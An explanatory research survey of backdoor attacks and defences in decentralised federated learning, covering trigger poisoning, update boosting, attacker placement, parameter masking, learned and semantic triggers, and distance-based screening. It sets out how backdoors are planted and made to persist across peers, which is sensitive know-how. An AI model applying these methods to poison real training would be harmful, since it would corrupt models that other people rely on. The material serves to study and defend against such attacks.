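# Defending decentralised federated learning against backdoor attacks

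## How peers train a model together, and what a backdoor is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants who do not want to share it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In their version, photos and typed messages stay on the phone, and only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, pass between the phone and a central server. In decentralised federated learning (DFL), the participants, or peers, send their models directly to each other instead. Researchers have proposed DFL for uses including hospitals and connected cars.

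A dishonest peer can train its own copy of the model to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a small square stuck on it. Peers in DFL repeatedly average their models with their neighbours' models, so a backdoor in one model can spread to many.

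### One round of training

Peer *i* begins a round with its own model, a long list of parameters *w*. It draws a small batch of its own examples and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on them. It then computes the gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter grows, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction: *w* ← *w* − η*g*, where η is the learning rate. After many such steps the peer sends the trained model to its neighbours, the peers it has a link to, and receives theirs. Then it mixes them. In the form that Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, use, the model that enters the next round is

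*w_i* = *a* · (own model) + (1 − *a*) · AGG(neighbours' models)

"Own model" means the peer's model just after local training. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. AGG is whatever aggregation rule the peer applies, such as the plain mean or the median of each parameter.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for this setting, has a default set-up of 20 peers with ten neighbours each, and *a* is 0.5. Under a plain mean, each neighbour supplies 5 per cent of a peer's next model. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparser network of 16 peers with three neighbours each. Each peer gives all four models, including its own, the same weight, so an attacker supplies 25 per cent of a neighbour's next model.

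Both are cases of an older, more general scheme. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put the weights into a matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that peer *i* gives to peer *j*'s model. Every row sums to one, and a zero means that the two peers have no link.

The choice of *a* matters even without an attack. Fang and colleagues found that existing robust aggregation rules produced models with high error rates when a peer fed its own model into AGG as just one more input. When Bouchiha and colleagues lowered *a*, so that peers relied more on their neighbours, backdoors persisted more under the more permissive defences, but raising *a* reduced accuracy.

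Whether averaging parameters produces a good model can depend on how the models started. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, each on its own 600 images, and averaged each pair. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model. When a server coordinates training, it sends everyone the same starting model each round. In DFL, peers start every round with different models. In *BackDFL* this is true even of the first round, which Bouchiha and colleagues consider the most realistic arrangement. Averaging therefore has to make the models more similar as well as combine what they have learned.

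### What goes with the server

In server-based federated learning, the server starts each round by sending the current global model to a random fraction of the participants. They train it on their own data and send back their updated models. The server averages these, giving more weight to participants with more examples, and the average becomes the next global model.

A central server can become a communication bottleneck. Lian and colleagues showed that traffic at the busiest machine grows with the number of participants when there is a server, but only with the number of neighbours when there is none. On slow networks, their decentralised algorithm ran up to ten times faster than training with a server. Fang and colleagues add that a server is a single point of failure and that everyone has to trust it, since it can alter anyone's model.

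The server is useful to a defender, though, because it receives all the updates in a round and can compare them. It also holds the one model that everybody uses, so an operator who discovers a backdoor has only that model to repair.

A DFL peer has only what Fang and colleagues call a "partial view". Suppose that three of *BackDFL*'s 20 peers are malicious (the benchmark's default share of 15 per cent) and are placed at random in the network. Simple counting shows that about one honest peer in eight will have all three as neighbours, so 30 per cent of the models it receives will be bad. About one in twelve will have none. Neither kind of peer can tell which it is, so a rule that assumes a fixed share of bad neighbours will be too lenient for some peers and needlessly harsh for others. Biswas and colleagues add that a peer judges the models it receives partly by its own data, which are not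 typical.

There is also no single model to repair. Each peer finishes training with its own model, and a peer that cleans its model during training soon averages it with its neighbours' models.

### Graphs and uneven data

A graph shows which peers exchange models, with peers as points and exchanges as links. In a ring, each peer has two neighbours. In a regular graph, every peer has the same number of neighbours, so *BackDFL*'s "regular-(20-10)" means 20 peers with ten neighbours each. In a random graph, each link is random, so some peers have more links than others. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) also uses small-world graphs, which combine tight clusters with short paths between peers, and scale-free graphs, in which a few hubs have very many links. Its four graphs of 60 peers compare as follows.

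| Graph | Links | Mean number of neighbours | Mean distance in steps | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 166 | 5.5 | 2.56 | 5 |
| Small-world | 360 | 12 | 1.88 | 3 |
| Scale-free | 576 | 19.2 | 1.68 | 3 |
| Complete (everyone linked) | 1,770 | 59 | 1 | 1 |

Distance matters because a model's influence spreads one link per round. On a ring of 60 peers, the farthest peer is 30 links away, so an attacker's influence takes 30 rounds to reach it. On any graph in the table, it can reach every peer within five rounds. The scale-free graph has more than three times as many links as the random one, so a difference in attack success between the two could come from the hubs or from the extra links.

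Papers also use the word "ring" for different systems. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies a ring of 100 nodes that take turns to train, each sending its model to the next 66 nodes clockwise. The nodes train in ring order, but each receives models from two thirds of the network.

Data also differ from peer to peer. If all the examples were dealt out at random, each peer would hold a fair sample of the whole, and its loss would on average equal the overall loss. Such data are called IID (independent and identically distributed). Real data are mostly non-IID. For example, one hospital sees more of some disease, and one driver sees more motorways. To simulate this, most experimenters follow a recipe from *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019). They draw each participant's class proportions from a Dirichlet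 distribution, a standard distribution over proportions, with a parameter α that sets the unevenness. All participants get the same mix as α approaches infinity, and each gets examples of a single class as α approaches zero. Bouchiha and colleagues use 0.5 by default, and Biswas and colleagues try 0.25, 0.5 and infinity on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

Uneven data helps attackers because it makes honest peers look suspicious. An honest peer whose images are mostly of cats will send out models that lean towards "cat", and to a neighbour with few cats this can look like a backdoor with "cat" as its target. When α is low, a defence that did well on IID data may therefore reject good models.

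### What counts as a backdoor, and how to score one

Biswas and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that almost always classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but almost always assigns the same inputs to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is added. Their default trigger is a 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image. The attacker adds the square to some of its own training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the model.

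The first half of the definition separates backdoors from untargeted attacks, which only ruin the model's accuracy. Sinha and colleagues test two untargeted attacks. In one, the malicious node sends random numbers instead of a model; in the other, it sends the average of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount. The drop in accuracy makes a successful untargeted attack noticeable, whereas a successful backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. Much of the literature on robustness to "Byzantine" participants, meaning those that may send anything at all, reports only untargeted attacks, and a defence's success against these is weak evidence that it stops backdoors.

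A targeted attack without a trigger falls between the two. The attacker wants wrong answers on a fixed list of chosen inputs. In *FL-WBC*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) tested their defence against this attack in a system with a server. They argue that their analysis also applies to backdoors because it assumes nothing about the attacker's objective.

Two numbers describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. In DFL, every peer has its own model and so its own ASR. Biswas and colleagues report the average over honest peers, while Bouchiha and colleagues report the worst honest peer. The average can be much lower than the worst case. With one attacker among 16 peers and no defence, Biswas and colleagues measured an average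 ASR above 60 per cent on CIFAR-10, but above 80 per cent among the attacker's direct neighbours. Comparing ASRs across papers therefore requires checking whether each is an average or a worst case.

Durability is the number of rounds a backdoor stays effective after the attacker stops. In *BackDFL* the attackers are active for a fixed window, rounds 30 to 60 in the main experiments. Bouchiha and colleagues count the rounds from the end of that window until the worst honest peer's ASR drops below a threshold such as 50 per cent, and they also record the ASR at the end of training. Both figures are needed because a backdoor whose ASR settles at 45 per cent counts as gone by the first measure, although the second shows that it is still effective. If training ends before the ASR drops below the threshold, the count of rounds is only a lower bound.

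### What attackers control and what honest peers can see

Threat models in this field share most of their assumptions. The attacker fully controls a minority of peers and can change their data, their training procedure and the models they send. In *BackDFL*, the attacker controls 15 per cent of the peers and poisons a quarter of the data on each. In the work of Syros and colleagues, 5 per cent of the peers is enough if the attacker chooses them well. Malicious peers may ignore the models their neighbours send, so that averaging does not dilute the backdoor in their own models, and they may send different models to different neighbours. They cannot change which peers are connected. An open network may also let one person join under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack, so a few people may control 5 per cent of the peers.

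Researchers make different assumptions about what an attacker knows. Fang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows everyone's data, the aggregation rule and the whole graph. Bouchiha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule but not the graph. Biswas and colleagues assume the attacker knows the graph and the defence but not the honest peers' data. Syros and colleagues vary how much of the network the attacker can see, from all of it down to a fifth of the peers. These assumptions affect how much weight a good result deserves, because a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it may not work for long.

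An honest peer knows much less. It receives its neighbours' models, but it does not know which neighbours are malicious, how many there are, or what trigger they use, and it usually does not know the graph beyond its own links. Biswas and colleagues relax this a little by letting peers also talk to their neighbours' neighbours and by assuming that each peer has a minimum number of honest ones around it. Every honest peer also has its own clean data and full access to its own model, so it can compute any property of its own loss near its current parameters.

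### Steep and flat directions

A model with just two parameters, *u* and *v*, is enough to show what there is to compute. Let its loss be

L(*u*, *v*) = 5*u*² + 0.0005*v*²

The lowest point is at (0, 0), and the gradient is (10*u*, 0.001*v*). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature, or the rate at which the gradient changes. Here it has 10 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is a valley with steep walls in the *u* direction and an almost level floor along *v*.

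Suppose that someone pushes the model to (1, 1) and ordinary training resumes with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step halves *u*, so ten steps nearly undo that part of the push, leaving *u* at about 0.001. Each step multiplies *v* by 0.99995, so *v* is still 0.9995 after ten steps and 0.95 after a thousand.

If the coefficient of *v*² were exactly zero, training would never change *v*. Directions like this, which the Hessian maps to zero, make up its null space, or kernel. They matter for backdoors because an attacker's change along them can outlast the attack.

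Real networks have many nearly flat directions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) examines these eigenvalues in small networks with 4,611 parameters, trained on a memory task. By one common measure, about 23 directions accounted for the curvature. The loss used there measures how far the outputs drift from those of the trained network, which is not quite the same as training loss. There was no clean gap between steep and flat directions, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off, between a thousandth and a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue. In practice, then, "the null space" is approximate, and its size depends on the cut-off. It is also local, because a long enough step along a flat direction can still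 change the loss, and the flat directions themselves change as the parameters move.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero grows at least in proportion to the network's width. For a network built with ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, the number grows with the square of the width, whatever the data. Some of these zeros arise because doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves every output the same. A change that leaves every output the same cannot hold a backdoor, so the directions useful to an attacker are those that look flat on clean data but change what the model does with triggered inputs.

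Computing the whole Hessian is impractical. The larger of the two digit classifiers that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 parameters, which is small by modern standards, yet its Hessian would have nearly 2.8 trillion entries and take up about 11 terabytes at four bytes each. Most methods need only the Hessian's product with one vector *d*. This Hessian-vector product is how the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction *d*. In the two-parameter example, the direction (0, 1) gives (0, 0.001), so a step along the valley floor barely changes the gradient. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute this product exactly without building the matrix, by differentiating the gradient along *d*. In a 2024 benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, computing one product took two to three times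 as long as computing one gradient in the software library JAX, and four to five times as long for some models in PyTorch, another such library.

### Screening and local correction

An honest peer can intervene at two places in the update rule. In screening, it changes AGG to reject, down-weight or clip (shrink to a maximum size) the models it receives. In local correction, it changes how it trains, or edits its own model directly, to weaken a backdoor that may already be in the model.

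An experiment with a server shows why both are needed. Sun and colleagues tested two standard screening rules, the median and the trimmed mean of each parameter, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Ten devices took part in each round. When five of them were malicious, the rules failed to stop the attack, and its effect lasted into rounds in which nobody attacked. Screening had no malicious updates to remove in those rounds, because the honest devices were now carrying the damage. Sun and colleagues also observe that how long the damage lasts depends on the Hessians of the participants' local losses, which the server cannot compute. DFL removes that obstacle because the peers that aggregate also train.

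A node can combine screening with local correction. In *FedSharp*, a node first discards models that deviate unusually from the median and keeps those with the lowest loss on its own data. It then trains with an added penalty on large gradients, which requires a Hessian-vector product at every step. But Sinha and colleagues designed that penalty to counter noise in radio links and ran no backdoor experiments. There is much more evidence on screening, and *BackDFL* alone compares thirteen defences. Bouchiha and colleagues left out methods that alter local training because these did not fit their model of the system, so their results do not cover local correction.

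## How a backdoor enters training and spreads between peers

A malicious peer trains, sends its model and receives others on the same schedule as an honest peer, and its model has the same format. It differs in the data it trains on, the loss it minimises and, in some attacks, how much it scales up its changes to the model before sending them.

### From poisoned examples to a neighbour's model

The attacker first adds the trigger to some of its own examples and relabels them. Syros and colleagues simulated whole attacks in peer-to-peer networks. In their tests on handwritten digits, they poisoned half of each malicious peer's images. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned only one image in 200, and the attack still reached almost 100 per cent ASR after 100 rounds.

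The malicious peer then trains on both kinds of example together. Its objective is a sum:

L_attack(*w*) = L(*w*; clean examples) + λ · L(*w*; triggered examples)

λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, which hides the attack. This accuracy probably also helps the backdoor spread, since a model that has learned the real task should average better with honest models than one that has learned only the trigger. The second term ties the trigger to the target class. Honest peers almost never see a triggered input, so their data do not directly contradict that link.

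Some attackers then amplify the change that training made to their model. Suppose training has moved the malicious peer's parameters by Δ. A neighbour that gives this peer's model a weight of *p* takes on only *p*Δ, but if the attacker multiplies the change by a boosting factor *B* before sending it, the neighbour takes on *pB*Δ. In a plain mean over 13 models (a peer and 12 neighbours, the average number in the small-world graph of Syros and colleagues), *p* is about 7.7 per cent. With their boosting factor of 10, the neighbour would take on about 77 per cent of Δ in a single round.

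Syros and colleagues found that more boosting raises ASR but lowers clean accuracy. Unusually large updates are also easier for neighbours to notice or clip. Part of the gain in ASR is temporary. In the study's tests on images of digits and clothing, ASR peaked in the first few rounds, while the models were still poor, and dropped once the honest majority began to offset the boosted updates. It then climbed again as training went on. The early peak was smaller with less boosting or fewer attackers.

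After averaging, the neighbour trains on its own clean data and sends its model, which now carries the backdoor, to all its neighbours in the next round. Those peers may have no link to the attacker, and they receive the backdoor from a peer that has followed every rule.

### Distance from the attacker

How far the backdoor gets depends on a contest between averaging, which passes it on, and honest training, which may wear it down. A simplified ring shows how the two combine. One malicious peer ignores everything it receives and sends the same displaced model every round. Each honest peer gives equal weight to its own model and those of its two neighbours, then trains. Let *s* be the share of any displacement that survives a round of honest training, and let *e_k* be the share of the attacker's displacement in the model that a peer *k* links away sends. Once the values settle,

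*e_k* = (*s*/3) · (*e_{k−1}* + *e_k* + *e_{k+1}*), with *e_0* = 1

On a long ring the solution is *e_k* = *r^k*, where *r* < 1 satisfies *r* + 1/*r* = 3/*s* − 1. If honest training undoes 10 per cent of the displacement each round, *r* is 0.57, and a peer five links away carries 6 per cent of the attacker's displacement. If training undoes 1 per cent, *r* is 0.84 and the same peer carries 42 per cent. If training undoes nothing, the whole ring eventually takes on the attacker's displacement in full. Training undoes less in a flat direction of the loss, so a backdoor there spreads farther than one in a steep direction, even though the peers average in the same way.

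ASR need not fall in proportion to the displacement, because a classifier can switch to the attacker's class once the displacement passes some threshold, so ASR has to be measured directly. In the 16-peer test by Biswas and colleagues, the single attacker's direct neighbours acquired the backdoor first, and their ASR rose above 80 per cent. The other peers acquired it later and reached about 60 per cent. Each peer had three neighbours, so at most nine peers could be within two links of the attacker. At least six of the 15 honest peers were therefore three or more links away, and in this test distance slowed and weakened the backdoor without stopping it.

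Biswas and colleagues also asked what would happen if honest peers could somehow recognise and refuse a fixed share of the malicious models. The average ASR still reached 55 per cent when they refused half, and 34 per cent when they refused three quarters. The malicious models that got through all pushed the honest peers' models in the same direction, and those peers passed the change on to others.

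In *DBA-DFL*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had one malicious peer train its model to label a particular picture of a shark as a ship. CIFAR-10 has no sharks, so no honest peer had training data on them. As training went on, the researchers gave the same picture to other peers' models. The farther a peer was from the attacker, the more its record of answers differed from the attacker's.

Liu and colleagues used this to let attackers estimate how far apart they are in the network. Each attacker plants a distinctive picture and tracks how strongly the other attackers' pictures register in its model over the first 100 epochs of training. A small neural network, trained beforehand on a system with known distances, converts each record into an estimate of the number of links between two attackers. The estimates were less accurate at long range, where a faint signal is hard to distinguish from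 no signal. Even so, they weaken the protection peers might expect from keeping the graph secret.

### Where the attackers sit

If distance matters, an attacker who can choose which peers to compromise should choose well-placed ones. Syros and colleagues tested this with three malicious peers out of 60, or 5 per cent, on a set of handwritten digits called EMNIST. They compared a random choice with four measures of a peer's position in the graph:

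- Degree is the number of neighbours.
- PageRank, which began as a way to rank web pages, gives a high score to peers whose neighbours are themselves well connected.
- Effective network size (ENS) is *n* − 2*t*/*n*, where *n* is the number of neighbours and *t* is the number of links among those neighbours.
- The clustering coefficient *c* is the share of all possible links among the neighbours that actually exist.

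The last two are closely related. Since *c* = 2*t*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), ENS equals *n* − (*n* − 1)*c*. A peer with six neighbours that have no links to each other has an ENS of 6 and a clustering coefficient of 0. If all six are linked to each other, both are 1. Among peers with the same number of neighbours, ENS is therefore higher for those that bridge separate groups, while the clustering coefficient is higher for those in the middle of a tight group.

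Partway through training, when clean accuracy was 90 to 93 per cent, attackers chosen by degree, PageRank or ENS were generally about twice as successful as those chosen at random. Clustering coefficient was not among the best criteria, which fits the idea that an attacker inside a tight group keeps reaching the same peers. But once clean accuracy reached 97 per cent, the attack was highly successful however the attackers had been chosen. On CIFAR-10 too, the choice mainly affected how quickly the attack succeeded, so good placement matters most when training stops early.

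The paper's headline result changed between versions. The first version, with Yar as lead author, reported an ASR of 42 per cent with 5 per cent of peers malicious and a loss in clean accuracy of at most 2 per cent. The latest version reports an ASR of 99 per cent with the same share of malicious peers and clean accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Some of the gap may come from when the researchers measured ASR, since the latest version shows it climbing steeply late in training. The latest version also averages ASR over all participants. If these include the three attackers, the reported figure is at most five points higher than the honest peers' average.

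The results for crashing nodes also changed between versions. The first version reported that attackers could strengthen the backdoor by crashing a small number of nodes. Crashes can do this because they increase the weight of each remaining model. If six honest models are missing from a mean of 13, that weight rises from 7.7 to 14.3 per cent. In the latest version, Syros and colleagues dropped the updates from up to six neighbours of each peer. This generally helped the attacker while clean accuracy was 80 or 90 per cent, but no longer helped at 95 or 97 per cent. The failures were random, so they could remove malicious peers as well as honest ones. An attacker who crashed only honest peers might gain more.

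Syros and colleagues also compared types of graph and found the scale-free graph the most vulnerable partway through training. They attribute this to the hubs that PageRank picks out, though the graph's extra links may also contribute. On CIFAR-10, with 30 peers, the attack took hold later on the small-world graph than on the random or scale-free graphs. If the small-world graph again had more links than the random graph and fewer than the scale-free one, the number of links alone cannot predict on which graph the attack takes hold first.

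The attacker does not need to see the whole network to decide where to place its peers. When Syros and colleagues let it see only a fifth of the network, clustered around a random starting point, the final attack success rate was 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent with a full view. Uneven data helped the attack. With a Dirichlet α of 0.1, few honest peers hold enough correctly labelled examples of any one class, so their updates do less to counteract the boosted malicious ones.

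### Fixed triggers, masked updates and learned triggers

These experiments all use a static trigger, such as a small square that never changes, so each round can build on the last. Biswas and colleagues instead had attackers move a 3×3 square to a random position within a 16×16 area every round. Without any defence, ASR fell from 79.0 per cent with the static square to 49.7 per cent with the moving one.

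Other attackers keep the trigger but choose more carefully which parameters will hold the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) does this in a system with a server. A small number of parameters usually accounts for most of a gradient's size. The attacker uses the combined update from the previous round to predict which parameters honest participants will change next. It identifies the *k* per cent of parameters that changed most, sets its own gradient to zero for them at each training step, and trains the backdoor into the rest. Later honest updates then rarely change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

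Neurotoxin is meant to make a backdoor last after the attacker leaves. In one test, Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, while the server clipped every update. With ordinary training, the backdoor's success rate took 11 rounds after the attacker left to drop below 50 per cent. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above that level for 67 rounds. Neurotoxin beat ordinary training only when *k* was small, presumably because a larger mask leaves the attacker too few useful parameters.

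In DFL, no server sends out a combined update, so a malicious peer has to base its forecast on its neighbours' models. On non-IID data, this forecast may be wrong for peers farther away, because their honest training changes different parameters.

An attacker can also optimise the trigger's pixels until the model responds strongly to them. Earlier attacks did this using the attacker's own local model, but the trigger then lost much of its power on the global model, which honest participants' updates had changed. *A3FL* (2023), another attack on systems with a server, instead optimises the trigger against a simulated worst case, in which the global model is being trained to unlearn it. IBA (Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) learns a trigger that is hard to see and then implants it gradually. Like Neurotoxin, it mainly alters parameters that ordinary training is least likely to change.

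Bouchiha and colleagues ran all three attacks in DFL and found A3FL and IBA more effective than Neurotoxin. They attribute this to the optimised triggers, which are designed to evade filtering, whereas Neurotoxin relies on a static mask. Optimised triggers may also help because they can exploit patterns the model already responds to, so the attacker has less to change in the parameters. In DFL, a trigger must also work on many slightly different models at once, which resembles the problem A3FL was built to solve.

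### Dividing the trigger among attackers

An attacker who controls several peers can give each one only a piece of the trigger. Xie and colleagues introduced this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020 for systems with a server. A typical trigger consists of four short bars in a corner of the image. Four malicious participants each poison their data with one bar, and the attacker uses all four bars together on the finished model. Splitting the trigger is meant to make each malicious update look less suspicious than one trained on the whole trigger. They reported that DBA was stronger, more durable and harder to detect than an attack in which a single participant uses the whole trigger.

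Without a server, nobody averages all the pieces together. Liu and colleagues found that DBA became much less effective in DFL when attackers were bunched in one part of the network instead of spread evenly. They also found that it did worse than using the whole trigger, the reverse of the result that had made DBA popular. Their improved version uses the estimated distances to sort attackers into clusters. It splits the trigger within each cluster, so every part of the network has a full set of pieces nearby, and shuffles the pieces among the cluster's members each round. On a ring with ten attackers and no added defence, the average ASRs were as follows.

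| Averaging method | Plain DBA | Whole trigger | DBA in three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGD | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| Swift | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

Liu and colleagues used 40 peers by default, so ten attackers make up a quarter of the network, compared with 5 per cent in the work of Syros and colleagues. The gain over the whole trigger is also modest, seven points in one case and two in the other. With five clusters instead of three, the ASR under Swift was 75.2 per cent, lower than with the whole trigger.

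It is also unclear how much of the success of distributed attacks comes from splitting the trigger. Comparing four attackers who each have a piece with one attacker who has the whole trigger changes both the number of attackers and whether the trigger is split. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review with new experiments, examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors, including *DBA-DFL*, and found that none had compared a split trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers.

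Lian, Zeng and Wang tested the effects of adding attackers and splitting the trigger separately, in a server-based system of 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. They trained models with one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers each using the whole trigger, and the same four each using a piece of it. Some runs used 14 attackers. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. When attackers had an equal chance to tune their training with whole and split triggers, the effect of splitting the trigger among the same attackers ranged from a 16.5-point fall to an 18.5-point rise.

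They also repeated an experiment from the original DBA paper, in which attackers inject scaled-up updates one after another. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who injected once, similar to what Xie and colleagues had reported. When the four attackers each used the whole trigger, their ASR was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four using the whole trigger. So most of DBA's advantage came from having four injections, and splitting the trigger reduced that advantage.

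Splitting the trigger does help under some conditions. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, but 16.6 points ahead when Lian, Zeng and Wang moved the same bars to the four corners of the image. Overlap between the attackers' pieces also helped, with the backdoor keeping 10 to 14 points more ASR on CIFAR-10 when each attacker held two of the four pieces instead of one.

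They also found that the pieces become triggers themselves. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86 per cent of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. Liu and colleagues had concluded the opposite in DFL, where no single piece changed the model's answer, but they showed this for only one image, a handwritten 4. The server experiments provide much broader evidence, from 60 models trained on pieces.

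Nobody has yet run the same controlled comparison in DFL, and the balance could differ there. An extra attacker adds malicious updates, as it does with a server, but in DFL it also shortens the distance from honest peers to the nearest attacker, so the number of attackers should matter even more. Splitting the trigger carries an extra risk for the attacker, because a peer near only one malicious neighbour may learn only one piece. If that piece works alone, the peer has a backdoor that a test with the whole trigger may not measure properly.

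### Triggers that look natural

Squares and bars are convenient for experiments, but a person may notice them in the input. A semantic trigger is something that could plausibly occur in the data, such as sunglasses on a face. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), Herath, Zhao and Bagchi used such triggers in server-based federated learning and achieved high ASRs under several aggregation rules while keeping clean accuracy. They warn that testing only with artificial patches can make a defence look more robust than it is.

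Natural triggers give the model a less consistent signal than a fixed square would, because sunglasses sit in different places in different photographs and a cough can come at any moment in a recording. Repeated averaging may then dilute the backdoor before it takes hold. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) addresses this problem in DFL by working on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that its earlier layers compute from an input and its last layer uses to pick a class.

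In the speech task, the target class is the word "stop" and the trigger is a cough. The attacker takes recordings of "stop", mixes a cough into each and measures how the cough shifts the model's internal representation. Averaging these shifts gives a single direction that does not depend on where in the recording the cough occurs. During training, the malicious peer adds this shift to the representations of other words and trains the last layer to classify the results as "stop". The loss also includes the ordinary task, so the model stays accurate on clean recordings. The attacker never mislabels an example, since every recording with a cough that is labelled "stop" does contain that word. However, correct labels do less to conceal the attack in federated learning than elsewhere, because peers do not see each other's data anyway.

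Feng and Stiller tested ten peers, three of them malicious, with every peer linked to every other and IID data. After 20 rounds, CACTUS reached a mean ASR of 51.2 per cent on the speech task across nine aggregation rules, but ASR was between 85 and 96 per cent under five of the rules and at most 2 per cent under the other four. The means on the other tasks were 71.1 per cent for text, 25.7 per cent for device-behaviour records and 20.3 per cent for photographs of faces. The lower figures are hard to interpret because Feng and Stiller give no ASR for models trained without an attack, which would show how often the trigger causes ordinary mistakes.

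They then varied the network and the data for the speech task, keeping 30 per cent of the peers malicious. These results are again means over the nine rules.

| Setting | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Random graph, four neighbours on average | 43.5% | 95.6% |
| Random graph, six neighbours on average | 55.3% | 96.2% |
| Complete graph, 10 peers | 51.2% | 96.3% |
| Complete graph, 20 peers | 33.7% | 95.1% |
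| Complete graph, 50 peers | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Complete graph, 10 peers, non-IID data (α = 0.1) | 11.3% | 64.7% |

The ring's low ASR fits the earlier point about distance, since the backdoor has to pass through more honest peers. Distance cannot explain why ASR falls when a complete graph grows from 10 to 50 peers, because every honest peer is still one link from every attacker and 30 per cent of the models are still malicious. Feng and Stiller suggest that larger models drift apart as the network grows, and the attack did hold up better with 50 peers on the device-behaviour task, which used a much smaller model. Another possible explanation is that they divided a fixed pool of paired recordings among the peers, so each attacker had about a fifth as many pairs to learn from with 50 peers as with 10.

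The non-IID result conflicts with that of Syros and colleagues, who found that uneven data helped the attacker. Their attackers boosted their updates tenfold, while those in CACTUS sent updates at normal size. Uneven data also badly damaged honest learning in CACTUS, cutting clean accuracy to 64.7 per cent, and it may be harder to plant a backdoor in a model that has not learned to recognise "stop".

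CACTUS also needs many more malicious peers than a static patch seems to. With one malicious peer in ten, it reached an ASR of only 1.1 per cent on speech, whereas Biswas and colleagues succeeded with a single attacker among 16. Training time may account for part of this difference. Under plain averaging with three attackers, CACTUS's ASR on speech was 3.7 per cent after five rounds, 31.4 per cent after ten and 95.4 per cent after twenty, when training stopped. Biswas and colleagues trained for 160 rounds on CIFAR-10. CACTUS may have needed more rounds in the ring or with a single attacker.

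## Screening and clipping what neighbours send

An honest peer can first try to stop a backdoor when it receives its neighbours' models, before it averages them with its own. To screen them, it must judge whether a model looks wrong using only its own model, its own data and the few models it has received. Researchers designed the defences below for DFL and tested them in that setting.

### Rejecting models that are too far away

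BALANCE, the defence that Fang and colleagues propose, relies on distance. Peer *i* accepts the model of neighbour *j* if

‖*w_i* − *w_j*‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κ*t*/*T*) · ‖*w_i*‖

Both models are the versions produced by local training. The bars denote the length of a vector, *t* is the current round and *T* is the total number of rounds. With the default settings, γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, a neighbour's model may differ from the peer's own by up to 30 per cent of the length of the peer's model at the start of training and 11 per cent at the end. The threshold shrinks because honest models should grow more alike as they converge. The peer averages the models it accepts and mixes the result with its own.

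For example, suppose a peer's model has just two parameters, (6, 8), so its length is 10. The threshold is 3 at the start, 1.8 halfway through and 1.1 at the end. If the peer's own model did not change, it would treat three possible neighbours as follows.

| Neighbour's model | How it differs | Distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6.6, 8.8) | 10 per cent longer | 1.0 | Throughout training |
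| (7.2, 9.6) | 20 per cent longer | 2.0 | For the first 41 per cent of rounds |
| (8, 6) | Same length, different direction | 2.8 | For the first 6 per cent of rounds |

Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE with 20 peers, four of them malicious, and ten neighbours each. A typical peer had 80 per cent of its examples in one class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the worst honest peer had an ASR of 100 per cent under plain averaging and 1 per cent under BALANCE. The worst error rate was 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when nobody attacked.

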